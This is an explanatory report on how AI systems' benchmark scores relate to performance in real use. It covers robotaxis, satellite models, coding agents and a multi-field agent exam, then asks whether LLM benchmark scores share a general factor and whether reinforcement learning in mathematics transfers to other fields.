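There is some evidence of trouble after a launch. Waymo opened Austin to riders in 2025, and the school district there recorded at least 19 cases that year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The company recalled its software in December. But a Waymo car also did this in Atlanta, so the system may have handled the situation badly in general, not just in Austin.

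### A satellite model on a new satellite's images

In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) report a rare measurement of a model's accuracy before and after it was adapted to new equipment. They shrank a model pretrained on satellite images from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes so that it could run on a spacecraft. The small version did about as well as the large one on five standard tasks.

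They then tested it on images from Kanyini, a small Australian satellite whose pixels cover 75 metres of ground, compared with 20 metres in the cloud-detection training images. Without adaptation, the model sorted image tiles into cloudy and not cloudy with only 39.8% accuracy, worse than tossing a coin. The team kept the pretrained part frozen, retrained the small output layers on labelled Kanyini images, and reached 97.2%. In flood detection, however, the model did slightly better on Kanyini's images than on those from the satellites it had learned from, even before adaptation. Its score for overlap with the true flooded and dry areas was 82.4 out of 100, and adaptation raised it to 91.5.

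The same model therefore failed at one task and improved at another when it was moved to a new camera. A forecaster could not have predicted from its scores on the original images which task would fail. The failure was also easy to repair, since the adapted model did well even with a quarter of the labelled images.

The test in space was more limited than the paper's title suggests. A fault cut off Kanyini's camera, so the researchers measured accuracy on the ground, using images the satellite had already returned. They ran the model in orbit on separate equipment aboard the International Space Station, but the imager there had also failed, so they had to upload a prepared set of scenes. At first, running the model brought the computer close to its heat limit and it shut itself down, which had not happened in the laboratory. With fewer processor cores running, the model finished and gave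 the same results as on the ground. The test shows that the model can run in orbit, but not how accurate it is on images fresh from a camera in space.

### Coding agents and working developers

For language-model agents, the best comparison between tests and use comes from programming. In early 2025, the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. In the same months, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, paid experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

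The two results measure different things. An agent passes a benchmark problem if its code passes the project's automated tests, but a developer also has to explain the problem, read the result and bring it up to the project's standards. METR (2026) examined the last step separately. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

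Maintainers disagree among themselves, so METR also gave them changes that people had written and that the projects had in fact accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline:

adjusted score = share of the AI's changes approved / share of the human changes approved

The adjustment divides an agent's approval rate by 68%, so 34% approval becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, some because the code was untidy and others because they broke something or failed to solve the problem.

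This result should be read cautiously because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the work, and because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The size of the gap is better established than its trend. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release. On one of the three projects, approval rose faster than the benchmark score. These figures qualify Lee's claim that programming has a very small sim-to-real gap, which may hold for whether a program runs but less so for whether colleagues will accept it.

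METR repeated the developer trial from August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part the first time, tasks took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to count the hours spent on each task.

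Other methods produce much larger estimates. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people involved. The researcher who ran the analysis calls this a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group that made a similar estimate, explains that this method overstates the gain because engineers without AI would have written less code, or something else, rather than the same code more slowly. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The survey is weak evidence on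 its own, because developers' own estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. Together, the evidence suggests that a real slowdown in early 2025 had turned into a speed-up by early 2026, but nobody has measured the size of that speed-up well.

### Agents' Last Exam

The developer trials cover one profession, whereas *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to test agents on work from many. The researchers collected 1,490 tasks from 55 fields in which people work mainly on computers. Practitioners submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual report into structured accounts. An agent gets a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the necessary software, and a program usually compares the agent's output with the expert's. The researchers released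 about a tenth of the tasks and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train on them.

In June 2026, the best combination was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's coding agent. It completed 24.0% of the public tasks in full and none of the hardest 38, but scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. Graphical software can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 in Codex passed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks that need no Windows desktop. Sun and colleagues sorted another agent's failures and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field. So a high score on one benchmark of computer work was little help in predicting the score on a benchmark of longer and more specialised work.

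Scores have risen quickly since. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported a new result in July. Later results come from Snorkel AI's leaderboards for *Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the version in use by late November.

| Version and public tasks | Model | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 152 tasks (June) | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% |
| Version 1, 152 tasks (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% |
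| Version 1, 147 tasks (autumn) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% |
| Version 1.1, 122 tasks (November) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% |

Part of the rise comes from the change of version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on version 1 and 43.4% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%, each with the same agent software. The safest comparison is within version 1, where the best score rose by 14 points in less than six months.

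Sun and colleagues also found that two leading models had similar strengths. With partial credit included, both averaged between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and below 25% in education. These profiles are a rough guide at best, because some fields have very few public tasks. Version 1.1 has only two each in education and law.

They argue that an agent that passed the whole exam would be ready to do the work professionally. One reason for doubt is that METR's maintainers rejected about half the code that had passed its tests, and a grader that checks a finished file can't tell whether a client would accept it. The exam may also understate how useful agents are. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit but passed 45.9% of tasks in full. Someone who can find and fix the remaining errors may find work that the exam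 counts as a failure quite useful. How useful depends on how long the checking takes, which the exam doesn't measure.

### What the cases share

Except for the walking robots, the systems that did well in actual use had first been tested under the conditions of use or adapted to them. Waymo first drives in a new city with a person at the wheel, and Du and colleagues retrained their output layers on the new satellite's images. The MASAI trial measured how radiologists and software performed together. The walking robots needed neither step because the simulator already reproduced the conditions that mattered.

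Most of the successful systems also had a limited job and a fallback for when they failed. A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and Waymo could withdraw from freeways and continue in the cities. The Thai clinics could refer patients to a specialist, but this was expensive for the patients, so the system's cautious rejections became a problem.

Some of the four kinds of gap are easier to foresee than others. External validation gives forecasters a rough range for the effect of different data on radiology models, but the satellite result shows that the loss can be far greater in other fields. Tests of the model alone don't reveal gaps that come from workflow, and people have found these only by trying the system in actual use. Gaps that come from the measure of success can make a benchmark overstate or understate results in use, as the mean scores and full passes on Agents'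 Last Exam illustrate.

These cases can't show how often AI systems perform worse in use than in testing, because researchers chose them for being informative and companies tend to publish results from products they kept. They do show that a gap found at launch is often temporary. Google's model matched specialists in Thai clinics, the satellite model recovered with a small amount of new data, and AI probably went from slowing developers down to speeding them up within about a year. Closing each gap took local data, a change in how people worked or a better model, so a forecast of deployment needs an estimate of how long those take in that field.

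## Does it show spillover when language models' scores rise together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different fields. This doesn't show that improving a model at programming also improves it at maritime law, because the scores would look much the same if companies had improved each skill separately.

### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a model's ranking on a mathematics benchmark predicts its ranking on a coding benchmark nearly as well as on another mathematics benchmark. One passage on Epoch's page swaps the 0.79 and 0.68 and counts 15 benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks had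 as few as five models in common.

Principal component analysis summarises a table of such scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. With ten benchmarks, the first component would explain all the variation if the scores rose and fell in perfect step, and little more than a tenth if they were unrelated.

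Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component, one version of the general factor, explained about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the scores.

The second component was barely larger than one would expect from random numbers. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Since the first component already covers overall level, the second describes only strengths and weaknesses relative to that level, so the negative weights do not mean that Claude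 models are bad at mathematics.

Other researchers have found a general factor in different data. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models' results on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of human intelligence. But nine of the 12 tests came from a single exam, MMLU, which probably raised the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on 10 benchmarks. In an earlier and much smaller study, however, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) identified three factors rather than one in 29 models' results on 27 tasks.

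### One number for each model

Epoch uses this agreement to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that one quantity, the model's capability C, determines its expected score on every benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, which is higher for benchmarks that separate models more sharply. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 2. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Raising its capability to 2.5 lifts those scores to 95% and 27%, so the same improvement adds about twice as many points on the hard benchmark.

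A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models link the tests they did take.

Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average of about 14 points a year. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so scores can move by a point or two, and its *Claude Opus 4.5* page, for example, gives the best score as 173. The page also shows that Claude Opus 4.5 ranked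 second of 148 models when Anthropic released it in November 2025 and now ranks 65th of 248, with a score of 152.

Progress on the index seems to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues' best fit puts the change in April, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 on their original scale, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.65. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 90% acceleration from that month. However, when Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

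The index fits most benchmarks well. On benchmarks for which Ho and colleagues had more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. The exceptions suggest that companies specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

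Epoch now also publishes separate indices for some fields, scaled so that a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to score 170 in maths. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software. The six-point gap between Astra's two field scores equals about five months of progress at the average pace. A gap of that size may not matter for forecasting the year in which models will reach some level, but it does matter for choosing a model for programming.

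A high index also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### One ability or many?

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. A developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything, including tasks that nobody tested. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay to improve all of these abilities at the same time, and the scores rise together.

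Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of web text, and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this weak evidence, and the second component is so small that it might be noise. If it is real, it rules out only the strictest version of the deep world, in which a company can't give its models any particular strengths. A single broad ability plus some specialised training would produce the same pattern.

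Another clue is that developers buy specialised data and build practice environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvement were enough. But they might do so because training on one industry's tasks also helps with others.

### Two unrelated skills that rise together

Correlations between scores are, by themselves, little help in determining whether there is spillover, as a small calculation shows. Suppose one team improves a company's models at chemistry, another improves them at translation, and neither team's work affects the other skill. Both scores rise by 10 points a year. Each model's scores also vary randomly around this trend, independently for each skill, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

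The correlation between the two scores across models is

correlation = trend variance / (trend variance + noise variance)

The noise variance is 3², or 9. If release dates are spread evenly over T years, their variance is T²/12, and a trend of 10 points a year adds 10² times that to the variance of the scores. Over three years, the trend variance is 100 × 9/12 = 75, so the correlation is 75/(75 + 9), or about 0.89. Over one quarter, the trend variance is 100 × 0.0625/12 = 0.52, so the correlation is 0.52/(0.52 + 9), or about 0.05.

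More generally, if K benchmarks all have correlation r with one another, the first component explains a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. The last column of the table gives this share for five unrelated skills, where the lowest possible value is 20%.

| Period covered by the models | Trend variance | Correlation between two skills | Share explained by first component, five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
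| Three years | 75 | 0.89 | 91% |
| One year | 8.3 | 0.48 | 58% |
| One quarter | 0.52 | 0.05 | 24% |

Widening the range of release dates can therefore be enough for a first component to explain 91% of the variation across five unconnected skills, more than in most of the studies of real models.

A low correlation within one quarter wouldn't favour the contingent world either. Suppose instead that one underlying ability rises by 10 points a year and determines both scores, apart from the same random noise. The equations are identical, and so are the correlations over any period. The two cases differ only in whether the 10 points come from one cause or two, and we can't tell which from the scores.

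Real benchmark data have the same weakness. Epoch points out that its data for METR's time-horizon measure, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the comparison, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other benchmarks.

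### Taking out the release date

Researchers can remove the effect of time by fitting a trend to each benchmark and comparing how far each model lies above or below it. In the example above, this would leave only independent noise, and the first component's share would fall to about 20%, or somewhat more in a small sample.

Krakauer (2026) made this adjustment in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation before he removed the trend and 77% afterwards. Every pair of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date in one field tended to do so in the others, so release date can't fully explain the correlation.

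Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reached a similar result with newer and more complete data. He used a July 2026 leaderboard for which one firm, Artificial Analysis, tested every model under the same conditions. Across 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variation. Release date explained about half the differences between models on the leading factor. Zhu then split the variation that the benchmarks share into three factors. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of that variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Even after the adjustment, the standard test for the number of factors still found only one.

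Zhu also tested whether the average of a model's other scores predicts its results on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. That average explained 77% of the variation in models left out of the calculation, while release date and model size explained 46%. Using three factors raised the 77% to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

This evidence counts against the simplest contingent world, in which all companies improve at the same pace, but much less against one in which companies differ in money, staff and computing power. A richer company can pay for more work on every skill, so its models will be ahead on all of them even if no skill helps another. In the example, the average correlation of 0.71 that Krakauer found after removing the trend would appear if such differences moved all of a model's scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of about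 4.7 points. That is less than six months of progress at 10 points a year. Gaps of that size are common between companies, and between a company's best model and its cheap one.

Ilić and Gignac's data suggest a related cause, model size. Half their models joined the leaderboard within about 100 days of one another, so differences in date could explain little of the 66% figure. But the models ranged from about 100 million to more than 80 billion parameters, and the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. Larger models did better at nearly everything, with the fastest gains up to about 10 billion parameters.

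Forecasters need to know which of these shared causes is at work, but a table of scores doesn't show it. A larger model trained on a broad collection of text may well improve in fields that nobody targeted, such as maritime law. That isn't spillover in the strict sense, because no field's training helped another. Spending money on separate data for each skill can also make scores rise together, but it wouldn't improve performance in untargeted fields.

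### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided models by period and calculated the first component separately for each, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He argues that the general factor peaked when every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data. He thinks it then weakened as companies began to specialise and to release reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. If he is right, a forecaster should expect skills to spread less evenly in future than they did in 2023.

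The last figure can't support much of this, because it rests on only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the data for the period before, which covered seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in one shuffled dataset in 20. With four models, chance produces large shares even more often. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% also rests on few models, eight for the first figure and seven for the second. In none of his tests was a second factor larger than chance would produce, and he calls the evidence for one only suggestive.

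Krakauer finds another sign of specialisation after subtracting the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turn negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He concludes that models gain in some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Once a model's general level is removed, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a high score on some benchmarks requires a low one on others. With five benchmarks weighted about equally, the average correlation must be close to −1/4 whether or not there is a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, which suggests two narrower groups of skills.

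### Missing scores and uncertain units

Many models lack scores on many benchmarks, so before its component analysis, Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may make the first component look stronger than it is, because a law score estimated from models with similar scores on other benchmarks will tend to follow the general pattern.

The general factor doesn't depend on filling in missing scores, though. Zhu used only configurations with complete scores, as Krakauer did for his main result, and both found larger first components than Epoch did. The index itself also uses only the scores that exist. The drawback of complete data is that they mostly cover prominent models that somebody thought worth testing on everything.

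*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about AI measurement, raises the separate objection that the index's units have no fixed meaning. The curve in Ho and colleagues' formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same improvement as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but give different step sizes. Epoch says that a jump from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the essay argues that this follows from the choice of curve, not from a discovery about the models.

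The choice of units matters less for the question of spillover than it might seem, because it doesn't explain why the scores agree. The essay acknowledges that replacing index values with simple ranks gives nearly the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the two. When Zhu used ranks, his first factor became more dominant, at 94.5%.

The objection weakens claims about the speed of progress more. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models were trained for. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from a change in the tests. The same doubt applies to any transfer slope that uses the index as its source, because the slope depends on how much improvement a point on the index represents.

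A general factor can also miss abilities. The ADeLe Team, which develops scales for describing what AI tasks demand, points out that factor analysis detects only differences between models. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, never appears as a factor. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, so a study of those two models could find a very strong general factor that does not measure this ability.

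### What would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from giving one of two identical models extra training in a single field, but scores of released models can also help if researchers choose the test carefully. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no company has trained for and checking whether results on it follow the general factor. Scores in a neglected field should rise about as fast as the rest if one ability drives everything, and hardly at all if companies pay for each skill separately.

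The answer could lie anywhere in between. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on popular benchmarks and 4 points a year on a neglected one of similar difficulty. The transfer slope is then only 0.4, but the correlation could still be close to 1, as it was for the photographs of household objects.

This test is hard to run well. Outsiders don't know what companies train on, so they can't be sure a field is neglected. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is. Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing the tasks before seeing any scores, keeping them private and publishing the results whatever they are.

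The timing of investment would also be informative. If a company buys legal training data and its law scores jump while its accounting scores stay on trend, the law gains probably came from that separate investment. Companies rarely disclose such purchases, but a rougher comparison is possible between tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress on the hard-to-check tasks may not have sped up along with programming and mathematics. Those tasks are also harder to train on, so a lasting gap between the two kinds would favour the contingent explanation.

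Even a clear rise in scores in a neglected field would not prove spillover from better training in popular subjects, because newer models are often also larger, and their size could explain the rise.

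## Does training a language model in one field improve it in others?

Since 2025, several groups have tested for spillover directly by training a copy of a model further in one field and comparing it with the original in others. Most trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, on mathematics. This usually made the models better at programming. Its effect in other fields varied widely, and it sometimes lowered scores.

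### Training on answers that a program can check

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the size and direction of the change depend on

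advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and is right four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the problem has no effect on the model.

The main alternative is imitation, in which researchers train a model to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, but this version of it needs answers that a program can check. Law, management and much of medicine have few such answers, so forecasters need to know whether gains in fields with checkable answers carry over to them.

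### Mathematics training on one base model

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

The reinforcement-learning copy scored 87.8% on 500 competition problems, up from 60.4%. It also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. The imitation copy scored 85.0% on the competition problems but fell to 21.9% on programming. It also dropped from 69.2% to 42.3% on a test of following instructions, while the reinforcement-learning copy stayed at about 70%.

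Huan and colleagues sum up such results in a transferability index:

index = (average relative gain in the other fields / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100%

The reinforcement-learning copy's reported index of 79.6% on other reasoning tasks (84% when calculated from the listed scores) is weak evidence that most of the mathematics gain carried over, because almost all of it comes from one planning test, ACPBench. The base model scored only 10.7% on that test, so a rise to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15%. The index is also 741.5% for a second imitation copy, which got worse at programming and at health-exam questions. The changes in percentage points are a safer guide than the index.

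### A near-repeat with a second model

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same mathematics problems and base model, and added Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows the changes in points after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
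| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Health exams (HEAD-QA) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Programming, science and planning improved in both Qwen runs, but results for instructions and false statements differed, as did the size of nearly every gain. The planning test shows one reason for the differences. The two Qwen copies scored 65.4% and 66.1% after training, but the base model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other. A base model often continues a text instead of answering the question, so its score, and any gain measured from it, can depend heavily on how researchers prompt it.

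Gemma gained much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other fields. The "IT" in its name stands for instruction-tuned, which means Google had already trained it as an assistant. That may explain the small gains, but the two models also come from different families, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training field does not reliably predict results in other fields.

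A copy of Qwen trained on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems scored 30.2% on a second programming test, up from 23.6% with mathematics alone, and 72.1% on planning, up from 66.1%. Its tool-use score was still about 10 points below the untrained model's.

Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores over the first 200 steps of mathematics training and used them to predict the scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but much worse for the spillover into programming and planning.

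### Three fields compared

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, one on programming problems, and one on questions that depend on knowledge of a subject, using 40,000 problems for each. They tested all three copies on 16 benchmarks, which covered areas including medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

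The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two fields combined. It improved at programming but got worse at the knowledge questions. The copy trained on programming also got worse at the knowledge questions. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics, stayed about level at programming and got worse in its own field. None of the three had a statistically significant gain across the fields it had not trained on.

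The last copy failed in its own field, which suggests that "knowledge" is too broad to count as one domain. A question about drug trials has little in common with one about contracts. A finance model released by another team shows the same problem. Its score on checking claims against tables fell from 64% to 48% after its finance training.

Hu and colleagues argue that the pattern does not depend on the starting model. When they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between the gain in mathematics and the change elsewhere was again about 5 points. But this model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant. For a forecaster, whether other fields improve or decline slightly matters more than the similar gap.

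Compared with the versions their developers started from, 18 released models on average gained 2.9 points in the fields they were then trained on and lost 3.2 points in other fields. The changes in other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Because the developers used different methods and data, the three controlled runs are better evidence.

### Chat training that improves mathematics

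In the experiments described so far, researchers varied the field but always used a program to score the answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied both. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another trained on open-ended requests from chat conversations, without being given correct answers. Its scores came from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers.

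| Test | Base model | Mathematics training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, and both improved programming scores by about 24 points. Because the training field made so little difference, training probably made the models better at using abilities they already had, rather than teaching them much new mathematics or programming.

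Other results in the study support this. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the programming score to 83.5%, as high as training on 5,000 did. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored just 32.9% on the programming test before training, far below the 4B model, and 87.2% after mathematics training. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know less about programming, so its first score probably understated its ability. Yin and colleagues also checked whether the mathematics gains came from neater formatting. Only 1.8% of answers had formatting mistakes before training, and most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors.

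A model can unlock an existing ability only once, so a forecaster who sees large gains across many fields from training a base model shouldn't expect similar gains from the next round of mathematics training. This would also explain why spillover was smaller for Gemma and for Hu and colleagues' starting model, which had both already had such training. None of these experiments gave the same training to both a base model and an already trained version of it, which would test the idea directly.

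The gains also differed between checkable and open-ended work. Mathematics training raised the model's score on open-ended requests, but to less than half the score produced by chat training. Another language model judged those answers, and when Yin and colleagues replaced the judge, all the scores fell sharply but their order stayed the same. Many professional tasks resemble the open-ended requests more than the mathematics problems.

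### Why the same training helps one task and harms another

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a model of how training changes a language model's choice of approach. Suppose a language model can tackle a problem in several ways, such as algebra, exhaustive search or recalling a fact. Training on mathematics favours the approaches that work in mathematics and suppresses the rest, while the model's original preferences among the favoured approaches survive. In the extreme case,

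chance of a suitable approach after training = P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Say that it uses approach A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and that training favours A and B. On a new task that needs B, the chance of a suitable approach rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. On a task that needs C, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training has helped with one task and ruined another without teaching the model anything new.

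Real training stops well short of this extreme but shows signs of it. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers took an approach absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. These approaches may be new, or the untrained model may use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

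*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified features inside language models that seemed to carry the gains from reinforcement learning across tasks. It then tested these features on two tasks not used to find them, one on logic and one on everyday physics. Switching the features off in two models trained with reinforcement learning cut scores by 12 to 25 points, and strengthening them in the models without that training raised scores. These results come from a selected subset of questions, so the drops across the full tests may be smaller.

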